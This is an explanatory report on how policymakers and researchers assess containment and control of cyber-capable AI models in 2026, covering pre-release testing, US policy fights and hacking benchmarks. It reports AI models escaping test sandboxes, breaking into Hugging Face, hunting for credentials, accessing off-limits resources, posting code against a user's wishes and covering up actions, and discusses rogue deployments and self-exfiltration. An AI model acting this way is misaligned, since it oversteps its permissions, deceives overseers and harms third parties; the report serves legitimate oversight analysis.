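# Cyber-Capable AI Before Release: How Policymakers and Security Researchers Assess Containment and Control

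## What does it mean for an AI model to be contained and controlled?

In AI policy and security research, *containment* means keeping an AI model, its underlying files and its actions inside the systems and uses that its developer has allowed. *Control* is the developer's ability to notice what the model is doing, stop it and correct it. Both became urgent policy issues in 2026, when AI models gained the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software without human guidance, and some of those models escaped the systems where their developers were testing them. Legislators and security researchers now ask developers to show, before releasing such a model widely, that it will stay within bounds. What developers would need to show depends largely on which bounds are meant.

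### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest model behind ChatGPT or Claude. A model becomes an *agent* when a developer gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and lets it work through many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a chatbot might suggest a hotel, while an agent could also compare prices, fill in the booking form and pay the deposit.

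A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, comparable to a back door whose latch does not quite catch. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw, such as lifting the door's handle while leaning on the frame. A flaw is called a *zero-day* when the people who could fix it don't know about it, and so have had zero days to fix it. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes a zero-day that survived for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. It was found by Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose announcement in April 2026 set off much of the present debate. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to exploit it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the share of discovered vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited at 5 to 6 per cent, because exploitation has taken skilled people so much time,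 and treats Mythos's ability to exploit flaws without human help as the real novelty.

A *sandbox* is a computing environment that isolates whatever runs in it from other systems. Phones use a form of sandboxing to stop a game from reading the owner's text messages. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. They are stored in files, so anyone who copies those files can run the model elsewhere while the original stays where it was.

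### Four things "contained" can mean

A developer who calls a model contained may be making any of four claims.

Calling a model contained and controlled may mean that it cannot reach the internet or anyone else's computers from its test environment, or sandbox. OpenAI (2026) reported a containment failure in July, when its models left an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

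A developer who calls a model contained may also mean that nobody can steal its weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the word exfiltration for cases where a rogue employee, or the model itself, makes and distributes an unauthorised copy. The paper separates exfiltration from other harms because the developer loses all control of the copied model. Whoever has the copy can train away its safety measures and run it without monitoring.

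Developers also try to stop users from getting a model's help with an attack. They train models to refuse such requests, add *classifiers* (programs that screen requests and answers for signs of an attack) and sometimes restrict who gets access. These controls fail when a user gets the help anyway. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, though according to Just Security they got into only a handful.

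The remaining claim is that the model itself does only what its instructions cover. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos Preview, asked to end a single evaluation job, shut down others too. That failure did not require a broken sandbox, a theft or a malicious user.

Proof of any one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. The weights of a model under test can be on servers outside the sandbox, so even a perfect inspection of the sandbox would not establish who can log in to those servers. Filters on customers' requests offer no protection in tests for which the developer has switched them off, or after someone steals the weights. A model that follows instructions exactly will also follow an attacker's instructions, unless something else makes it refuse. Even failures that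 sound alike can leave the developer with different options. Just Security notes that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A developer can cut off an intruder who is using a model on the developer's own systems, but not someone who holds the weights.

The four do interact. A model that always followed its instructions would put little strain on its sandbox, and one that escaped its sandbox might reach its own weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Delaney and colleagues quote, therefore includes theft by the model itself among the insider threats that developers who sign the code must guard against. Some safeguards also address more than one problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists content filters and similar monitoring methods as useful against both malicious users and misbehaving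 models. A developer still has to test the filter for each purpose, since detecting a criminal's request is different from detecting an agent that has strayed from its task.

### What a model can do, and what stops it

Tests of AI hacking usually measure capability, meaning what a model can do. Evidence of containment, meaning what stops the model, comes from different and sometimes nearly opposite experiments. To estimate the upper limit of a model's hacking skill, OpenAI runs its tests without the classifiers that protect the released product, and in the July test it used versions of its models that refused less. Policymakers can't infer from a high score under those conditions what an ordinary customer could get out of the product. If the same test is run with every safeguard on, the score will understate what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

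The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies these as separate questions. Under "cyber misuse", it asks how much AI systems can assist with attacks. It has another line of work on how well current safeguards prevent misuse, and a third on control, which concerns how people can oversee a system that is "somewhat misaligned", meaning that its behaviour departs from what its developer intended.

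Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence as a detective would, into means, motive and opportunity. Capability tests provide evidence of means. Motive covers whether a model would attempt something harmful, which developers study by tempting it in staged situations and by recording its misbehaviour. Opportunity covers the model's permissions and the gaps in the security and monitoring around it.

METR, an independent research group that evaluates frontier models, applied the same scheme to agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the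 companies' countermeasures. The reassuring part of that finding is evidence of the models' limited capabilities rather than of containment, and METR expected it to weaken substantially within months as the models improved.

### Misuse and loss of control

*Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses a model for an attack. *Loss of control* is harm done when a model acts outside what its operators intended and they fail to stop it in time. Some researchers reserve the second term for something worse. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. The report, written in February 2026, calls that state hypothetical. It also proposes a scale of warnings from level 0, where there are no signs of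 loss of control anywhere, through level 2, where there are isolated incidents in real use, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, also distinguishes between degrees, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. People who disagree over whether an incident was loss of control may only be using different definitions. For example, if a model escapes and does damage before defenders shut it down, that is loss of control under the broader definition but not under the think tank's.

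Much of the first commentary on Mythos was about misuse. Goldstein mentioned that the model had left its sandbox and posted details of the escape online, but spent most of the article on attackers, poorly defended infrastructure and the likelihood that rival developers would soon catch up. Three weeks after the announcement, Verma and Tkeshelashvili objected that this focus on misuse was too narrow. They wanted policymakers to consider what a highly capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits, as well as what a hostile user might ask of it.

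Their evidence came from Anthropic's own system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and behaviour. Early versions of Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials and accessed resources that were deliberately off limits. One posted internal code on a public site against the user's wishes, and some tried to cover up their actions. Anthropic had described the finished model as its best-aligned yet and as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

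The choice of reading affects which safeguards are adequate. Restricting a model to trusted customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, is sensible if misuse is the only worry. But that restriction would not have helped when early versions misbehaved inside Anthropic, where the users were already trusted.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili report Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents in the system card involved earlier versions, and that the final model was "greatly improved", although reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to have gone entirely. Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for its predecessors. Misuse had already harmed victims in the 2025 intrusions. The argument against treating Mythos *solely* as a misuse risk therefore looks sound, but the evidence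 does not settle whether misuse or misalignment is the larger danger. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the members of the US House of Representatives who founded an AI safety caucus in November 2026 named both dangers.

### From training to wide deployment

A frontier model goes through several overlapping stages on its way to the public. Training produces the weights. Staff then start *internal use*, using the model for the company's own programming and research, while they and sometimes outside groups test it. A limited release to selected customers may come next, and then *wide deployment* to the general public or to customers at large, though some models never reach that stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions several release options, including gradual release and access through a service that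 the developer hosts.

The stages before release can last weeks or months. Delaney and colleagues report that GPT-4 spent roughly six months in internal use and testing, though they think newer models get less. Anthropic was running an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, with no plan to make it generally available. A review that began only at wide deployment would not yet have examined that model.

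METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so as soon as it exists. Someone may steal the weights, or an employee may use the model for private ends. An agent working inside the company might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside servers. Pre-release testing works for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer, but testing an AI model after months of internal use is too late to prevent any harm already done. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, but the weights it keeps in storage are still worth stealing.

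Internal versions may also have fewer protections. Staff sometimes work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters, and a model in internal use may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. But far fewer people can use an internal model, and Delaney and colleagues judge that it would be no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Before release, the risk therefore comes less from hostile customers and more from insiders and the model's own behavior.

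Testing also creates risk. To measure a model's hacking skill, developers give it a hacking problem and turn protections off, so they rely unusually heavily on the sandbox to contain it. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI happened during such a test, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring evidence only before public release would not have applied to that prototype.

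An earlier check helps, but it has limits. Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before letting it work more broadly as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should play a larger role. METR wants dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use at the latest, but still considers testing before public release probably necessary because it can prevent harm by outside users. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, civil-liberties lawyer Toh (2026) calls for safeguards on risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases.

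### Who does the assessing

Developers hold the model, build its safeguards and decide when to release it. The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after release, but it is not a regulator, and techUK (2024), a trade association, stressed that the developer still decides whether to release a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, designates certain models as "covered frontier models" for their cyber capability under Executive Order 14409. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run their own tests, and METR also reviews developers' risk assessments. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks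 of loss of control*, but it relies on the companies for access to anything they have not released.

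## Who is asking for evidence of containment, and why?

The demand for evidence of containment grew out of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take over the whole machine.

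Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and feared that attackers would then get such models. It therefore limited Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Before offering such a model to everyone, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

No rule required Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from wide release. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic says the company had never formally planned to release this version widely and decided against it because of feedback from early testing.

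Some observers were troubled by how much depended on private companies, whether or not those companies had judged correctly. In Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab describes them as "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some security experts and open-source developers thought limiting access was the wrong decision and that every defender should have the model.

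The system card also contained some early, mixed evidence about containment. The escape that Goldstein mentioned happened in a test where a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to leave its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. Posting details online was the only part the model had not been told to do. Anthropic pointed out that the weights were on a separate, better-protected system, which the model had not shown it could reach. In an outside tester's trial, an early version found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox. Even so, Anthropic found it "alarming" that the industry was heading for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety.

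### The administration changes course

The Trump administration had favoured rapid development with few restrictions, but within a month of the announcement its officials were discussing checks before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that a White House office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. One source said this work had begun earlier, so Mythos was not the only cause. The next day, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

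Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went furthest. In Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he suggests that developers should release such models only once they are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration makes manufacturers show that a drug is safe before they sell it, so the comparison implied that developers would have to prove their models safe. Some of his colleagues wanted much less. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) mentions officials who were pushing for the government to see new models first, without any power to block them.

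President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had just spoken to Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, his former AI czar. A narrower version, Executive Order 14409, followed on 2 June. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks had secured a shorter, 30-day testing window and kept the scheme voluntary, although others had pushed to make it mandatory. Less than four weeks after Hassett's remark, the administration had dropped the idea that developers must prove a model safe before release.

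### Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the voluntary tests on the day of the signing. He noted that his committee had tried three years in a row to give the NSA this role (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). He also worried that the administration might use the testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan ends.

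Nine days later, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June about AI, innovation and affordability, Warner argued that voluntary tests were not enough. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a summary from the committee's Democrats, opens with exports of AI chips to China. Warner spoke only briefly about Mythos. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

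Warner was arguing for mandatory evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), though some social media users took his remark to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* also supports the policy reading. It gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Warner thanks God that the tool was Anthropic's and warns against relying on "a less ethical CEO" and voluntary testing, but the blog is a weak source for his exact words.

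About two weeks after the hearing, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web calls the test a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weak points, and stresses that nobody claims a real intrusion.

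Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* journalist whose article spread the quotation, soon regretted giving it without caveats. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports his view that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advises security teams to divide up networks, isolate important systems, get better at detecting intruders and plan to replace old software.

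The significance of the result depends heavily on how the test was run. If the testers placed Mythos inside a network and it pointed out old, unpatched flaws, the obvious remedy is to patch them. If it broke in from outside without skilled help, the government has a much stronger reason to care who can use the model. The public accounts don't settle which is closer to the truth. The result passed from a general to a senator to the press, and the accounts that emerged don't even distinguish between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

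Even a complete account would be evidence of the model's capability rather than its containment, since the agencies had chosen to run it on their own systems. But an official who has to act on such a claim would understandably want an independent check. The agencies have a good reason for secrecy, because a list of weak points in classified systems would help attackers. That is a reason to let trusted outsiders examine the methods and results rather than ask Congress to rely on a remembered conversation.

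### The June shutdown and the July escape

The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after private negotiations with the company. Officials at first kept their reason secret, but later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

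In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 4 August, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about both episodes. They used the escape to argue that the government "cannot be passive", but most of their questions concerned the government's own conduct (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked by what public standards and under which laws it decides that a model is too risky, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, whether a company can respond with its own technical evidence, and how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The senators accepted that some of the answers might have to be classified. They also wanted Congress to write the framework into law, which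 goes well beyond the voluntary partnerships that Warner had praised in June.

The demand came from Trump's own movement as well as from Democrats. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the movement urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

### What the other groups want

Several of the groups that took up the issue are not asking about containment itself. The security agencies first wanted access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not have Mythos. The NSA was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By late June CISA was testing the model too. Under the June order, these agencies are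 to help develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, which should measure what a model could do to American networks but not whether its developer can stop it.

Operators of power grids and water systems fear that attackers will find flaws faster than the flaws can be fixed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Goldstein that much of this equipment has gone years without updates, partly because a change in one place can cause failures elsewhere. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of organisations running such equipment applied patches at least monthly. Knowing that Mythos is secure inside Anthropic might reassure a water company, but the company's pumps would still have the same flaws, and another model could find them. IAPS proposes a version of Project Glasswing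 for industrial equipment because the main manufacturers of that equipment appeared to have been left out of the original.

IAPS also wants evidence for the government's own use. It objects that most evaluations, including those of Mythos, rely primarily on developers' reports, and it proposes funding CAISI to make independent assessments. It also suggests a bureau of cyber statistics to find out whether models that are better at hacking lead to more successful attacks. This second kind of evidence deserves much more attention than it gets in this debate, because without it officials can only guess how much harm a given evaluation score implies.

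Financial officials were involved early. On 10 April, the day Nolan's article appeared, the same magazine ran a headline about an emergency meeting with Wall Street's chief executives over Mythos. The order that Trump cancelled in May would have put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. This puzzled some in the industry because other agencies usually do that work. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. The clearinghouse suggests that the Treasury mainly wanted early warning of flaws so that banks and others could fix them.

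Allied governments have reason to fear losing access to AI models as well as being attacked. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the June shutdown caught the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance off guard. Some allies wanted to run their own safety tests, and in May an industry source told Axios there were doubts about whether a company could share a model with them while the US government was reviewing it.

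AI safety researchers come closest to asking for evidence of containment itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that the problem is often a model's autonomy rather than its coding skill. Someone who deploys such an agent cannot fully predict what it will do. To address this, a developer would have to show what its agents do when a task gets difficult, and whether anyone would notice if they went too far. This appears to be hard. Anthropic struggled to make its automated audits imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the early versions of Mythos had misbehaved.

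Anthropic has also asked for tougher rules. In June, it proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the rollout of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted testing and auditing as rigorous as the rules for aircraft. Two days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could already take a model off the market without any published tests.

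### The case against slowing release

Trump said he cancelled the May order because America was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and delay the benefits of AI. He also reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice. Musk and Zuckerberg, who lobbied alongside him, run companies that would have had to decide whether to submit their models.

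Some of the practical objections are strong. The cancelled order allowed for up to 90 days of government access before release, so a developer who took part would ship later than one who did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and CAISI probably does not have enough staff to handle that many. Officials who help to choose which companies get early access can also favour some over others.

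The argument that review would help China catch up is harder to assess. IAPS estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. A 30-day review would noticeably reduce that lead if it delayed development, but a developer can keep using a model internally and training the next one while the government tests it. The delay mainly affects customers and revenue. The same estimate also weakens the case for withholding a dangerous model, because it implies that withholding would give defenders months rather than years.

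Some analysts suspected that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing. Researchers at AISLE, an AI security firm, reported that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. But they had shown those models the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to find it among millions of lines. After the June shutdown, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking such tools from defenders was dangerous. If many models have these abilities, there is good reason not to single out one company, but more developers need to provide evidence that they can control their models.

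The senators who want more oversight also worry about driving customers to China. In their August letter, they note that Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese model while investigating the July break-in because American models kept refusing to help. But they draw the opposite conclusion from Sacks, arguing that clear rules would make American models more dependable. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar case in May. They conceded that delay would do some harm but thought it worth accepting. They warned that without a settled process, the government would make its demands through back channels, case by case, and overreach after the first serious incident. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic less than three weeks later.

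## How is the cyber capability of an AI model measured?

To measure a model's cyber capability, an evaluator gives it a hacking problem and some tools, lets it work without help, and checks whether it succeeded. The UK's AISI has done this since 2023 and has repeatedly had to make its problems harder as models improved. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to security puzzles, and now builds simulated company networks.

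Evaluators also decide how long the model may keep trying. They usually set this limit in *tokens*, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is about as much text as several long novels.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle in which the evaluator sets up a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string of text, the "flag", behind it. For example, the flag might be in the private files of a mock online shop with a faulty login page. The model has to find the weakness, exploit it and submit the string. Marking is easy because the string is either right or wrong.

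AISI has 95 of these tasks at four difficulty levels, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The harder ones include unpacking disguised malware, attacking encryption and exploiting errors in how programs handle memory. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI averaged the results of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens for the two harder levels and 2.5 million for the two easier ones.

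OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the expert tasks a few weeks later. Digital Today's comparison puts Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent rather than 73, which places it behind GPT-5.5 instead of ahead. A gap of a few points on this test is therefore very weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The tasks have also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped using its own set because its models had reached the top of the scale. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test can establish only a minimum level for its ability.

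### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI counts the steps the model completes and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all.

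Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of the attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit. It didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

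The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

These results were soon out of date. Anthropic gave AISI a later version of the same model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three or fewer runs out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The Cooling Tower results are harder to attribute to luck, because no model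 had finished that range before.

By July, The Last Ones had become much less useful for ranking the best models. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to let anyone download its weights. They reported that four publicly released models had solved The Last Ones, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 solved it once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 5 then solved it in eight attempts out of ten, according to a passage from its system card quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*.

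AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no attack route planted by its builders. AISI designed the network with likely attacks in mind and put the design through a security review, so a model could succeed only by finding a way in that the builders had missed. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) reports that human experts spent five months designing the challenge. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did.

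AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

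Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do as well about one time in twenty. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. The test conditions are a more serious reason for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off.

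AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models, though it expects to test some. The lack of results is not evidence that those models would fail. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In the September system card for the previous versions, it had already described those versions as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos Preview, which caused so much alarm in April, is now several generations behind.

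### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Other tests use flaws in software that people run, and some of these start from a known flaw. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 flaws that developers have already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the faulty code, the fix and a short description of the flaw, and tries to build a working exploit. It earns partial credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never managed to run its own code, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent.

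OpenAI suspected that this score was too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on this set, Astra scored 39 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 per cent.

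The drop from 100 to 39 doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the new result in terms of complete exploits, without partial credit. The comparison with Sol on the new flaws is much better evidence that the newer model is more skilled. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have learned from published reports.

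A third benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws and gives no partial credit. The model must break into the target and retrieve a flag, and an automated judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3. Astra's scores for turning flaws into exploits in the same month were thus 100, 42 or 39 per cent, depending on the flaws and the marking.

Tests that do not start from a known flaw are closer to real attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives the model current software or hardware and a goal, such as changing data it should not be able to change. Nobody knows in advance whether the goal can be achieved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of these 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of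 the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that people are not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model.

Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database and in a browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's usual layers of protection for the test, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

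OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. They gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but on a version that lacked some protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and conditions, so their findings don't contradict each other, but the model can clearly do more than Irregular observed.

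A working browser exploit is only one part of an intrusion. The attacker still has to get someone to visit a malicious page, move on to other machines and find something worth stealing. A company can also make the exploit useless by installing an update. Tests of exploit writing therefore show whether a model can produce a working exploit, but they show much less about what happens when someone uses it.

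### Task length

A score such as "73 per cent on expert tasks" is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. Some researchers therefore express capability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI assigns a human completion time to each of its shorter, self-contained tasks, runs the models on them, and calculates the task length at which each model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

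The main use of this measure is to show how quickly models are improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours in 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI did not know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

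The AI safety firm Lyptus Research, with the help of ten security professionals, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results for ordinary programming imply about four months. The doubling time is a matter of months in every estimate, but the exact figures are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are too short to measure the model's actual horizon.

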